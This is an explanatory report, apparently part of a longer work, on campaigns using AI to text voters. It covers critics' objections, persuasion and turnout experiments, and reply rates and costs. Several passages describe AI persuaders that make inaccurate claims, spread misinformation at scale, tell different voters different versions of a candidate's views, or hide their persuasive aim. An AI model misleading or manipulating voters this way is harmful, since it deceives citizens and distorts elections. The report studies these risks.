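A general Democratic dislike of AI doesn't explain the gap. Bloom and Makridis's *The Politics of AI* found that 27.8 percent of Democratic workers in the US used AI at work at least weekly in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 22.5 percent of Republican workers, a difference that disappeared after accounting for education, industry and occupation. A lack of money for new tools doesn't explain the gap either. Schneier on Security reported in 2025 that the progressive fund Higher Ground Labs had invested $50 million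 in campaign technology since 2017, while its Republican counterpart, Startup Caucus, had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022. Wilson's explanation fits these facts better than Santalucia's because it concerns the voters and unions that Democratic candidates need, rather than how Democrats feel about technology.

According to Axios, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but lets them use Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. A DNC official said that Gemini works well with the committee's existing tools and that staff were using AI more in 2026 than before. The restriction applies to the committee's own employees, and Democrats elsewhere evidently make their own choices. Greenwood reports that 82 percent of the Democrats in the Anchor Change survey preferred Claude.

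By the fall, Democrats had made their caution about AI a campaign theme. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quoted a Washington Post report that Republicans were "going all in on AI-generated ads" while Democrats avoided such ads and presented them as evidence of dishonesty. Five days before the election, Curi's *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (2026) reported that Democrats had bought $4 million in ads in key House races to test voters' anxiety about AI.

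Yet the best-documented cases of AI texting, Parsi's campaign and the Wisconsin effort, are on the Democratic side. The makers of Ashley, an earlier AI phone caller, also intended to work mainly with Democrats, according to The Japan Times.

One possible explanation is that Republicans text with AI more often but talk about it less. Another is that the partisan pattern in ads doesn't hold for texting. Opponents can attack a public AI-made ad, but a text conversation stays on one voter's phone, so a Democrat who worries about backlash may find texting a safer way to use AI. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, because they mostly measure AI use in general. Only about 12 of the people Anchor Change surveyed (18 percent) used AI for chatbots or automated replies to voters. The Republican lead is well supported for AI in general and for ads, but for texting it rests on the impressions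 of people in the business.

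## Why other texting firms, organizers and scholars object

Some of the sharpest criticism of AI texting comes from companies that sell texting services without AI. Josh Justice runs Peerly, a peer-to-peer texting platform, and Nathan Rifkin is co-CEO of Scale to Win, a progressive organizing and fundraising firm. Both firms could lose business to AI texting vendors if campaigns decide that software answers voters better than volunteers do. But either firm could probably add an LLM to its own product and charge for it, so self-interest doesn't fully explain their position. Academics and writers with no texting product share some of their concerns.

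Critics make three separate claims: that software shouldn't converse with voters at all, that campaigns have better uses for AI, and that AI texting becomes dangerous when it reaches millions of people. Justice could object to a bot even if it never made a mistake, and an honest, harmless bot could still waste a campaign's money.

### Whether software should talk to voters at all

Justice told Javaid that campaigns should reveal immediately that a voter is talking to a persuasive bot. He thinks a disclaimer makes AI texting "a lot better" but also "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing". Peer-to-peer texting was supposed to put voters in touch with a campaign's supporters, and a campaign that adds the disclaimer is admitting that the voter isn't texting with one.

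Ben Haynes, a senior partner at the consulting firm Elevate Strategies, has a similar view of campaign material in general. He told Deseret News that candidates should limit their use of AI even if voters can no longer detect it, because politics "should always be about people". Many voters seem to feel the same way. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that people in the US and UK considered outreach by a chatbot less acceptable than outreach by a person.

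Convos replies that it is open about what it does. Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections that the company is "not trying to deceive people" and that, anecdotally, some people have longer conversations when they know they are texting an AI. He also wants an ethical standard for using AI in campaigns. Tom Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that the virtual assistant is a modern type of grassroots organizing that does what grassroots groups always wanted to do, but at a larger scale. That overstates it, because organizing usually means bringing people together to act, and a private chat with software doesn't do that.

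Justice himself supplies a better reply in *Revolutionizing Political Messaging*, a promotional article for Peerly in Campaigns & Elections, where he says the company loved the idea of two-way dialogue but noticed that "it just wasn't happening". This supports the vendors' argument that many voters would get no answer without a bot. Justice can still argue that silence is more honest than a simulated conversation, but a voter who only wants to know when early voting ends would probably disagree.

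### A channel people already dislike

Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns told Javaid that campaigns should use AI to find new and measurable ways of reaching people, and that it is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

The overuse she blames happens because each campaign gains a little from sending one more text, while the annoyance hurts everyone who texts the same voter later. AI could make this worse, because a campaign has less reason to hold back opening messages once software can answer the replies for very little money. The few people who wrote back in Wisconsin may have had good conversations, but everyone else just got another political text. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who sometimes gets five a day, told Javaid that even if an AI claimed to give her personalized information, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that."

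Vendors think people dislike the kind of texts they have been getting, not texting itself. If they are right, opt-outs should fall and replies should rise when a campaign switches to conversations. Alter does accept that texting can still increase turnout and that generative AI might help.

Tech Policy Press' *Forget Deepfakes* partly supports her view that AI has better uses. It argues that people have paid too much attention to AI's ability to produce public content and too little to its ability to collect and analyze what voters think. But the idea first came from conversations with Shamaine Daniels and a political AI vendor, who were enthusiastic about interactive calls like Ashley's. Through those calls, the campaign could learn from voters only because a bot was talking to them.

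### The risk to the campaign

Rifkin refuses for more practical reasons. He told Javaid that the risks of generative AI outweigh the benefits, because a chatbot can give false information and people can lead it to "say some pretty horrific things". He is especially worried about bots that speak in the candidate's voice. Any voter list will include some of the opponent's supporters, who can try dozens of provocations and post the bot's reply to one that works.

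Vendors try to limit the risk by using approved material and handing off to staff. Convos's assistant in Wisconsin didn't speak as the candidate, but IONCandidate's persona is much closer to what Rifkin fears.

The risk also matters more to some candidates than to others. An incumbent who leads by 10 points has little to gain from a few thousand extra conversations and a lot to lose from one embarrassing screenshot. Ace Parsi, running far behind in West Virginia, has a lot to gain and little to lose. Rifkin's judgment could therefore be right for favorites without applying to long shots.

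### Misinformation and power at scale

Dietram Scheufele, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who studies how new technologies change communication, worries about the effect on elections as a whole. He told Wisconsin Public Radio that using chatbots with voters is a "slippery slope". People could always spread misinformation, he said, but before AI it was very difficult to do so at scale and in a way that "almost responds in real time to events".

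If a false rumor about broken voting machines started at noon on Election Day, a group that wanted to spread it could add one line to the material its AI uses. Within minutes, the software could text the rumor to thousands of people and answer each person's doubts. Because the texts are private, election officials might not find out in time to correct them.

Carroll's assurance that Convos uses only its client's data doesn't help if that data is false, and it covers only one company. In *How AI Is Transforming the Way Political Campaigns Work*, Sifry (2024) described vendors of AI callers and other campaign tools who planned to work mainly or only with candidates on their own side. He warned that bad actors, including foreign adversaries, would use similar tools.

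An AI can also mislead voters without saying anything false. *Just Wait Until Trump Is a Chatbot* (Sanders and Schneier, 2023) argues that an LLM could describe a candidate's views differently to each voter, as demagogues have always done. Restricting a bot to approved material limits this but doesn't prevent it. The bot could tell a homeowner about a tax freeze and a teacher about school funding, without telling either that the freeze might leave less money for schools. Sanders and Schneier suggested a public, anonymized log of chatbot conversations so that outsiders could catch these differences. Vendors that already store every exchange could build one, though removing names may not be enough to keep voters anonymous when they write about their jobs and families.

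Researchers who study persuasion also fear that AI will change who holds power. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that contests now decided by human skill could "hinge on access to the most powerful AI systems". Rich campaigns might buy better AI. Even if both sides had the same AI, its developer could influence the result by deciding which positions the model will argue for. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that special training can make models much more persuasive, which would favor whoever has access to it. This training also made the models less accurate.

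Sifry writes that a rich candidate with no real base could buy an army of AI volunteers. Needing volunteers is a rough test of support, because a candidate nobody likes will struggle to find people to work for free. Sifry also asks whether campaigns would move their volunteers to door-knocking once AI took over the calls, or recruit fewer of them. Campaigns that use AI don't have to recruit fewer volunteers. According to Deseret News, Zohran Mamdani used AI chatbots to organize volunteers in his winning campaign for mayor of New York.

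Vendors reply that AI helps the underdog, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that it could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. The researchers also found that AI lost its advantage over coached championship debaters when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. Campaign texts are short, so the best model may matter less in texting than in long chats. But an AI that only equals a coached debater is still impressive if a campaign can run thousands of copies of it. The concern about scale is therefore stronger than the concern about access to the best AI.

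### The argument from accountability

Justice's objection assumes that it matters whether a person does the talking. The most developed argument for that assumption is about accountability. Suppose a volunteer for Maria Ruiz, the invented candidate, tells Dana that the tax freeze won't hurt schools. The volunteer presumably believes it. Dana can ask her why, tell her about a school that lost two teachers, and perhaps change her mind. If the claim turns out to be false, the volunteer owes Dana an apology. An LLM has no commitment to the tax freeze that Dana could weaken, and it faces no consequences for being wrong.

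Jungherr and Rauchfleisch make this argument about campaigning in general. A voter can take contact from a human campaigner as a sign of real conviction, even if it is strategic, and can at least in principle hold that person socially accountable. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* explains accountability in conversation through the example of someone who tells you that the bank is open on Sunday. That person has an obligation to you in particular that the statement is true. A chatbot can produce the same sentence but doesn't seem able to have obligations to anyone.

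In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that speakers implicitly claim to be truthful about what they think and feel. Monti argues that a chatbot can't back up this claim because it has no inner states for its words to match, so it influences people in a way that isn't reciprocal. However, Habermas also distinguished speech that seeks mutual understanding from speech that is a means to an end. Most campaign outreach is a means to winning, whether a person or a chatbot does it, so the argument also counts against much human campaigning.

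One reply is that the campaign is accountable for its bot. Löhr discusses philosophers who treat chatbots as proxies for their owners, but he rejects this view because he thinks people have to treat a chatbot itself as responsible to make sense of a conversation with it. For campaigns, the proxy view seems stronger than he allows. People don't expect a leaflet to hold beliefs, and voters blame the candidate named on it for its contents. Ruiz can lose votes over what her assistant wrote, and Dana has the texts as evidence.

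The proxy view works less well for outside groups. Wisconsin voters couldn't vote against Defend Our Courts, for example. But they couldn't have done so either if the committee had hired people to send the texts.

### A scripted canvasser and a volunteer with AI replies

Human texters can refuse to say something, and this is a better argument for using them than their conviction is. A paid canvasser may not believe the script and may work for the other party next year. If a lack of conviction made AI texting wrong, it would make paid canvassing wrong too, and few people think it is. But a campaign that wants to spread a lie through canvassers needs many people willing to repeat it, any of whom might quit or call a reporter. An LLM may also refuse some instructions, but the campaign can reword them or try another model. This difference supports Scheufele's worry about scale more than Justice's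 objection to the practice itself.

The other hard case is a volunteer who sends replies that an AI wrote. Justice accepts AI that guides volunteers, and Peerly sells something close to this, called AMP AI, which sorts incoming messages and supplies "on-brand responses". A volunteer takes responsibility for a reply if she reads the suggestion and changes what she disagrees with, but her approval means very little if she approves 10 a minute.

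Dana can't tell how carefully the volunteer read the message, and she will probably assume that the volunteer wrote it. A bot that introduces itself as a virtual assistant at least doesn't give her that false impression. Convos's texts in Wisconsin were therefore more honest than AI-written replies sent under a volunteer's name.

Accountability is therefore a good reason to tell voters that an AI is writing and to give them a person at the campaign who can answer for it, but it doesn't justify a ban or show that every text needs a human to press "send".

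### Questions of fact in dispute

Evidence can't settle whether politics should be a matter between people. Much of the rest of the disagreement is about facts, and the critics don't all need the same ones. Alter's objection is strongest if AI texting achieves little, while the fear about persuasive power is strongest if it achieves a lot. The main open questions are:

- Do short text conversations with an AI change votes or turnout, and does a better model make much difference?
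- How many people reply, and do conversations make the others any less tired of political texts?
- Does disclosure put voters off, or do some talk more freely to an AI, as Missey says?
- How often does the AI give false answers, and how easily can a hostile voter get it to say something terrible?
- Do campaigns that use AI texting recruit fewer volunteers, or give them other work?
- Does AI texting help poor campaigns catch up with rich ones, or do the rich ones gain more?

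## Whether a text conversation with AI changes minds or turnout

In online experiments that paid people to chat with an LLM, conversations of 5 to 15 minutes changed political opinions, often by more than a campaign ad does. But nobody seems to have published a randomized test of AI texting in a real election, so any estimate of its effect on voters has to rely on those experiments and on field tests of ordinary campaign texts.

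### Persuading people to switch candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on 2,306 Americans during the 2024 presidential race. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump), picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, and explained why in their own words. The researchers gave these answers to a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. After three rounds of messages, participants rated their preference again.

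A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the think tank AEI. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points toward Trump.

The researchers also asked participants whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose 2.1 percentage points after participants talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose 1.4 points after they talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. This experiment had no control group that chatted about something else, so it is safer to compare the two groups with each other, since participants were assigned to them at random. The groups differed by 3.1 points in support for Harris and 2.2 points in support for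 Trump. Those differences combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite candidates, so a single campaign's chatbot would achieve only part of them.

The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections. In Canada the two groups differed by 8 to 10 points, and in Poland by 6 to 10. In a test with about 500 people, chatbots had even more effect on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Support shifted by roughly 10 to 23 points depending on the group, according to the referees' reports that Nature published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025).

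One likely reason is that Americans had held opinions about Trump for years, while few people had thought much about psychedelics. If so, the presidential result may understate what a chatbot could do for a candidate like Ace Parsi, whom most voters know little about, though none of these experiments tested an obscure candidate.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote. In the US, talking to a chatbot that favored their own candidate raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points out of 100 and Harris supporters' by 2.4. The increases came mostly from people who weren't already certain to vote. In Canada, the researchers found no significant increase among either candidate's supporters overall. All of these results are based on stated intentions, which nobody checked against turnout records.

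### Chatbots against campaign ads

AEI puts the 3.9-point shift at about four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. The comparison is rough because those ads were tested in other experiments with different participants.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared a video ad with AI chatbots. The study tested seven models on 19,145 people over two rounds. In the first round, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second ad arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others chatted with an AI that made the same case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The ad raised support for the policy by 13.5 points and the chatbots by 20.3.

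The researchers had planned the same comparison for an ad against raising the minimum wage, but participants saw a blank page because of a technical fault. They used the ad's result from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two samples, and estimated an effect of 5.9 points for the ad, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The second round, in November 2025, used newer models and no ad. In both rounds, Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model overall and xAI's Grok the least.

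These effects look much larger than the ones from the presidential race, partly because Chen and colleagues divided people into those who supported a policy and everyone else. A participant who moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement therefore counted as a new supporter. They also measured opinions only right after the conversation.

The result is good evidence that a conversation persuades more than an ad when people sit through both. It doesn't mean a campaign should move its ad budget to AI texting, because an ad can work on people who would never write back.

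### Conversation, tailoring and facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest set of experiments, which involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, exchanged 2 to 10 rounds of messages with an LLM that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

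Some participants instead read a 200-word argument by the same AI. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the written argument with GPT-4o and 52 percent more with GPT-4.5, both OpenAI models. This supports the vendors' case that a dialogue can be more effective than a broadcast. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies in which interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments had unusually many participants, so they could detect a three-point difference that a smaller study might miss.

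Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage from tailoring arguments to the person. In the British experiments, giving the AI a participant's opinions, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party, added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of tailoring added as much as 1 point. These results suggest that the data in a voter file would not make a texting bot much more convincing. But they don't show that answering a voter's own question is useless, since every chatbot in the British conversations could respond to what people wrote.

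Filling the conversation with facts helped more. When the British researchers told a model to focus on facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they simply told it to be persuasive. Across the instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values worked less well. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found that telling the chatbot to avoid facts cut the gain in votes for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, from 7.2 points to 2.5.

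Many of those claims were inaccurate. The researchers used an automated fact-checker, which they validated against professionals, and it rated 81 percent of claims across the British experiments as accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62 percent were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, and that 30 percent of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

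Lying didn't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made slightly more false claims but was no better at changing minds. The likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce 25 facts in nine minutes gets more of them wrong. In the later contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

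The importance of facts isn't settled, however. Chen and colleagues gave their models the same instruction to use facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. In the conversations they analyzed, citing sources and numbers had no clear connection with how far people moved, while suggesting a concrete action had a strong one. These are only correlations, and the AI may have suggested actions mainly to people who already seemed to agree.

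For a campaign, the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy depends on how closely the bot sticks to its approved material. A bot that can use only 20 checked facts about the candidate should make fewer false claims than the models in these experiments, but it will run out of things to say sooner.

### What happens when the AI has to keep it short

The chatbots in these experiments wrote far more than fits in a text message. In the second round of Chen and colleagues' study, a typical participant wrote 68 words in the whole conversation and the AI wrote 757. The contest between AI and human experts is the most useful experiment for judging AI texting because it also tested an AI that had to write briefly.

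Hackenburg and colleagues built a website that paired participants in the UK with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. Each participant rated one of 10 policy statements, chatted for up to 10 rounds and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Over four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. The last experiment was about donations.

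The researchers recruited skilled persuaders to give the humans a fair chance. They started with 132 ordinary participants, then added 87 of the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with more than 1,100 entrants. Next they recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Finally, they added 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations.

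The ordinary participants moved opinions by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament's top performers by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and it outperformed the human persuaders on all 10 issues. Among people who initially opposed a statement, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to the human groups.

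The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and restricting the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters a tool that showed how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. After eight hours with it, the debaters used more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. To match the AI to the debaters' measured message lengths and writing times, the researchers held it to about 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.

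The table compares each group with the unrestricted AI in the same experiment, which puts the debaters' original gap at 6.0 points. The 4.6-point gap above comes from an analysis that pooled three experiments.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
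| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters tied almost exactly. The unrestricted AI's advantage over the debaters came from how much it could write rather than special skill with words.

Campaign texts are also short. Fifty-one words are about 300 characters, which is a longish text. The unrestricted AI's average message would be around 1,700 characters, and a voter who got that from an unknown number would probably delete it. So the restricted AI is a better guide to what a texting bot can do than the unrestricted AI that beat the debaters.

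The coached debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, so the restricted AI must have moved them by about the same amount, roughly twice the effect of the ordinary participants. Campaign volunteers probably have more in common with those participants than with world champion debaters, so a texting bot could be no more persuasive than the best humans and still be more persuasive than the volunteers it replaces. The comparison with ordinary participants crosses two experiments, so it is less certain than the tie with the debaters.

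The researchers also changed length and speed together, testing one AI that was long-winded and instant and another that was brief and slow. They didn't test one that was brief and fast, as a texting bot is. Tom Carroll says Convos, for example, replies within 30 seconds. If the AI lost its advantage because it had to be brief, a texting bot would only tie with a coached debater, but it would keep most of the advantage if the 92-second wait was the cause.

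The evidence points to message length as the explanation. The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, even though its conversations had nearly as many rounds (6.4 against 6.5), so the difference came from its shorter messages. Participants' ratings of the restricted AI also fell most on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. But the wait may also have had an effect, because 90 seconds gives people more time to think of an objection than an instant 294-word reply does. Another experiment could separate the two effects by adding an AI that writes 51 words and replies at once.

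A text conversation also isn't limited to 10 rounds. A bot that makes two claims per message could reach 37 claims in 19 messages over a week, but it is unclear how many voters would keep replying for that long.

### How long the effect lasts

Most of the effect fades. In the British experiments with 76,977 people, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the shift in the presidential race remained after more than a month, but their evidence is weaker than that estimate makes it seem. They based it on whether the people who moved the most right after the chat had also changed their opinions the most a month later. When they compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups, about a quarter of the original difference in candidate preference remained, too little to distinguish from zero. About 16 percent of participants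 didn't return for the follow-up, which made a small effect harder to detect.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the people who had talked to an AI or a human expert, typically 10 months earlier. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human experts' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Because the effect fades, timing matters for campaigns. A conversation in June would have lost most of its effect by November. But campaigns do most of their texting near the end, and the effect of a conversation in late October needs to last only a few days. A bot can text the same voter again in the fall, but nobody has shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether the second conversation mostly restores the effect lost since the first.

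### Getting people to act

Campaigns need votes, and changing someone's opinion may not produce one. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions directly in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They recruited 14,779 people in the UK and had an AI try to get them to sign a real petition, for example on child poverty or facial recognition. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to get emails from the organization behind the petition.

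A persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral subject such as recycling. In the first study, participants also gave about 5 percentage points more of their bonus to the organization.

The most useful finding for campaigns is that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when, where and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the cause and got signatures mainly from people who did, which matches the division between persuasion and mobilization.

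If voting works like signing a petition, AI texting could be more useful for turning out supporters than for winning over opponents. But people could sign the petition in a minute as soon as the chat ended, while voting often means going somewhere days later. Such an effect can also fade within months. In an experiment on donations, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI and professional canvassers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6 percent. When the same people got a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

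### What ordinary texts do to turnout

The evidence on ordinary texts is better because it comes from randomized tests in real elections, which researchers checked against turnout records.

Text messages have a small effect on turnout. In a national experiment by Katherine Haenschen, Christopher Mann and Stephanie DeMora during the 2018 midterms, texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or one additional voter for every 400 people texted (Northeastern University, 2026). VoteAmerica's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs* describes a program Mann also worked on that year, which sent 25 million unsolicited texts and ran 16 randomized trials.

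Texts work better when people have asked for them. Tests in 2006, 2014 and 2016 found gains of 1 to 3 points among people who had signed up to get texts, according to VoteAmerica's *2016 "cold" SMS voter registration test results*. Most people on a campaign's list never signed up, so the lower figures are a better baseline for AI texting.

The effect of texts on turnout also varies by country and by who receives them. *Moving the campaign from the front door to the front pocket* (Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues) reports four experiments with more than 300,000 Danish voters. Texts raised turnout by an average of 0.74 percentage points, with effects in individual experiments ranging from 0.33 to 1.82 points. *Mobilizing peripheral partisan voters* (Shaw, Dun and Heise) reports that in three competitive California congressional districts in 2018, texts significantly raised turnout among evangelical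 Christians who vote irregularly.

A text's content can also matter. In a 2016 test, unsolicited texts telling young voters where their polling place was raised turnout about as much as nonpartisan mail usually does, while texts asking people to make a plan for voting didn't raise it. VoteAmerica's *2016 "cold" SMS GOTV test results* notes that the two kinds of text also differed in timing and personalization. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the petition experiments, where planning was one of the best ways to get people to act.

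These figures are averages over everyone texted, including people who never read the message, which makes them hard for AI conversations to raise. If 1 percent of voters reply, as in Wisconsin, and the conversation makes them 3 points more likely to vote, turnout across the whole list rises by 0.03 points. The conversation would have to raise turnout among those who reply by 25 points to match the 0.25 points that ordinary texts achieved in 2018. Most of the effect of texting on turnout therefore probably comes from the reminder itself, which campaigns can send without an AI.

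### Why voters may react differently from paid participants

Messages that work in survey experiments don't always work in a campaign. In 2024, Thad Kousser and colleagues studied a public information campaign meant to increase conservative Texas voters' trust in elections. Similar messages had shown large benefits in survey experiments. AAAS's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports that the campaign increased neither turnout nor general confidence in elections.

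There are several reasons to expect a similar gap with AI texting. The participants in these experiments had signed up for online studies and expected to spend time on a task. A Nature referee worried that people who choose to talk to a chatbot for several minutes may also be more open to its arguments, and that distraction and cynicism would weaken the effect in a real campaign. A typical conversation in the contest with the debaters lasted 14 minutes, while a voter who gets a text while making dinner may read only half of it.

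Participants also had less reason to be suspicious than voters texted by a bot that reveals its purpose by naming its candidate in the first message. In the supplement to their article, Lin and colleagues write that they told participants in the presidential experiment that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They revealed the AI's instructions only afterward. Nature Asia (2025) reports instead that these participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In the petition experiments, the researchers told the AI to hide that it was trying to persuade.

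In most of the experiments, participants heard only one side from the AI and gave their opinion immediately afterward. During a real campaign, voters hear from both sides, and someone who chats with one candidate's AI assistant may get a text from the opponent the next day.

Nearly all of this suggests that the experiments overstate the effect of AI texting, but one difference could lead them to understate it. The researchers usually chose the topic, while a voter who writes to a campaign often has a question of her own. If she is undecided, a good answer might affect her more than an argument about a policy she never asked about. But she might instead be a loyal supporter whose vote was never in doubt, or an opponent who wants to argue.

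A campaign could test fairly easily whether AI conversations change minds or turnout. It would send everyone the same opening message, then randomly assign the people who replied to either a conversation with the AI or a short acknowledgment with a link to the candidate's website. Both groups would consist of people who replied, so the comparison would be fair. After the election, turnout records would show whether the conversations led more people to vote, and a survey could measure persuasion. At a 1 percent reply rate, the 1.1 million texts in Wisconsin would have produced about 11,000 participants, enough to detect an effect on turnout of about 3 percentage points.

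## How many voters reply, who they are and what it costs

In the best-documented AI texting program so far, Convos texted "undecided" voters in Wisconsin for Defend Our Courts in April 2026. The program supported Chris Taylor, a former Democratic state legislator running against the conservative Maria Lazar for a ten-year term on the state's Supreme Court. Taylor won by a wide margin, giving liberals a 5–2 majority on the court. How much the texts could have helped her depends on how many people answered them, and published counts of replies differ.

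### Two counts of the Wisconsin replies

Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. Deseret News puts the number at "more than 10,000 conversations". A secondary report gives more exact figures of 1,172,587 people texted and 21,316 conversations, and puts the cost at about $84,000. Neither news outlet mentions a cost, so any estimate of the cost per voter depends on that secondhand figure.

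Neither count of replies is defined, and both could be right. 21,316 is also "over 10,000", but a group promoting its own program would normally round it to "over 20,000". The lower count might be an early one, since the texts invited voters to reply at any time before they voted. It seems more likely that the higher count includes opt-outs and the lower one doesn't. If just under 1 percent of recipients replied only to stop the texts, that would be about 11,000 people, close to the gap between the counts. The reply rate would then be 1.8 percent with opt-outs and about 0.9 percent without them.

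Even the higher count is too small to explain a lopsided result. WisPolitics (2026) found that by late March Taylor and her allies had spent over $5.6 million on ads and turnout efforts, 15 times as much as Lazar's side did. The texting program's reported cost is about 1.5 percent of that sum.

### What vendors count as a reply

Other vendors' figures have the same problem. Subtext advertises a "peak" response rate of 4.77 percent for IONCandidate, nearly five times what it calls the industry standard, which puts the standard at about 1 percent. The one campaign it describes in any detail sent nearly 71,000 texts and got a 2 percent response rate, with opt-outs below 1 percent.

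Subtext adds that nearly 14 percent of the people who "engaged" gave money, for a total of 115 contributions. If each contribution came from a different person, about 820 people engaged. But a 2 percent response rate among the 71,000 people texted means about 1,420 people replied. The difference of 600 people is 0.8 percent of everyone texted, which is consistent with an opt-out rate just under 1 percent, so Subtext's response rate probably includes people who wrote back only to say "stop".

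Vector Political's numbers are harder to reconcile. Javaid reports that about 5 to 10 percent of people respond to texts, apparently relying on Vector's Marty Santalucia. At that rate, the 2.5 million texts Vector had sent would have drawn 125,000 to 250,000 replies, but Santalucia counts only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about 1 percent of the texts.

One possible explanation is that Vector counts only long exchanges as conversations. Javaid also reports that 10 to 20 percent of those who respond exchange 10 or more texts. That would be between 12,500 and 50,000 people, a range that includes Santalucia's 20,000 to 30,000. Alternatively, Vector may have texted the same people several times. If 400,000 voters got about six texts each and 6 percent of them eventually replied, Vector would have had 24,000 conversations, counting everyone who replied.

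| Program | Sent to | Reported count | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin, committee's count | Over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 responses | 0.9% |
| Wisconsin, secondary report | 1,172,587 people | 21,316 conversations | 1.8% |
| IONCandidate, one campaign | Nearly 71,000 texts | About 1,420 responses | 2% |
| Vector, stated reply rate | Not given | Not given | 5–10% |
| Vector, from its totals | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 conversations | 0.8–1.2% |

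A campaign comparing vendors should ask each one what share of the people it texted sent at least two messages other than an opt-out. Based on the figures in the table, that share is probably around 1 percent for all three.

### What a conversation costs

The Wisconsin program cost about 7 cents per person texted ($84,000 divided by 1,172,587). Dividing that by the reply rate gives a cost per conversation of $3.94 using the higher count of conversations and $8.40 using the lower one.

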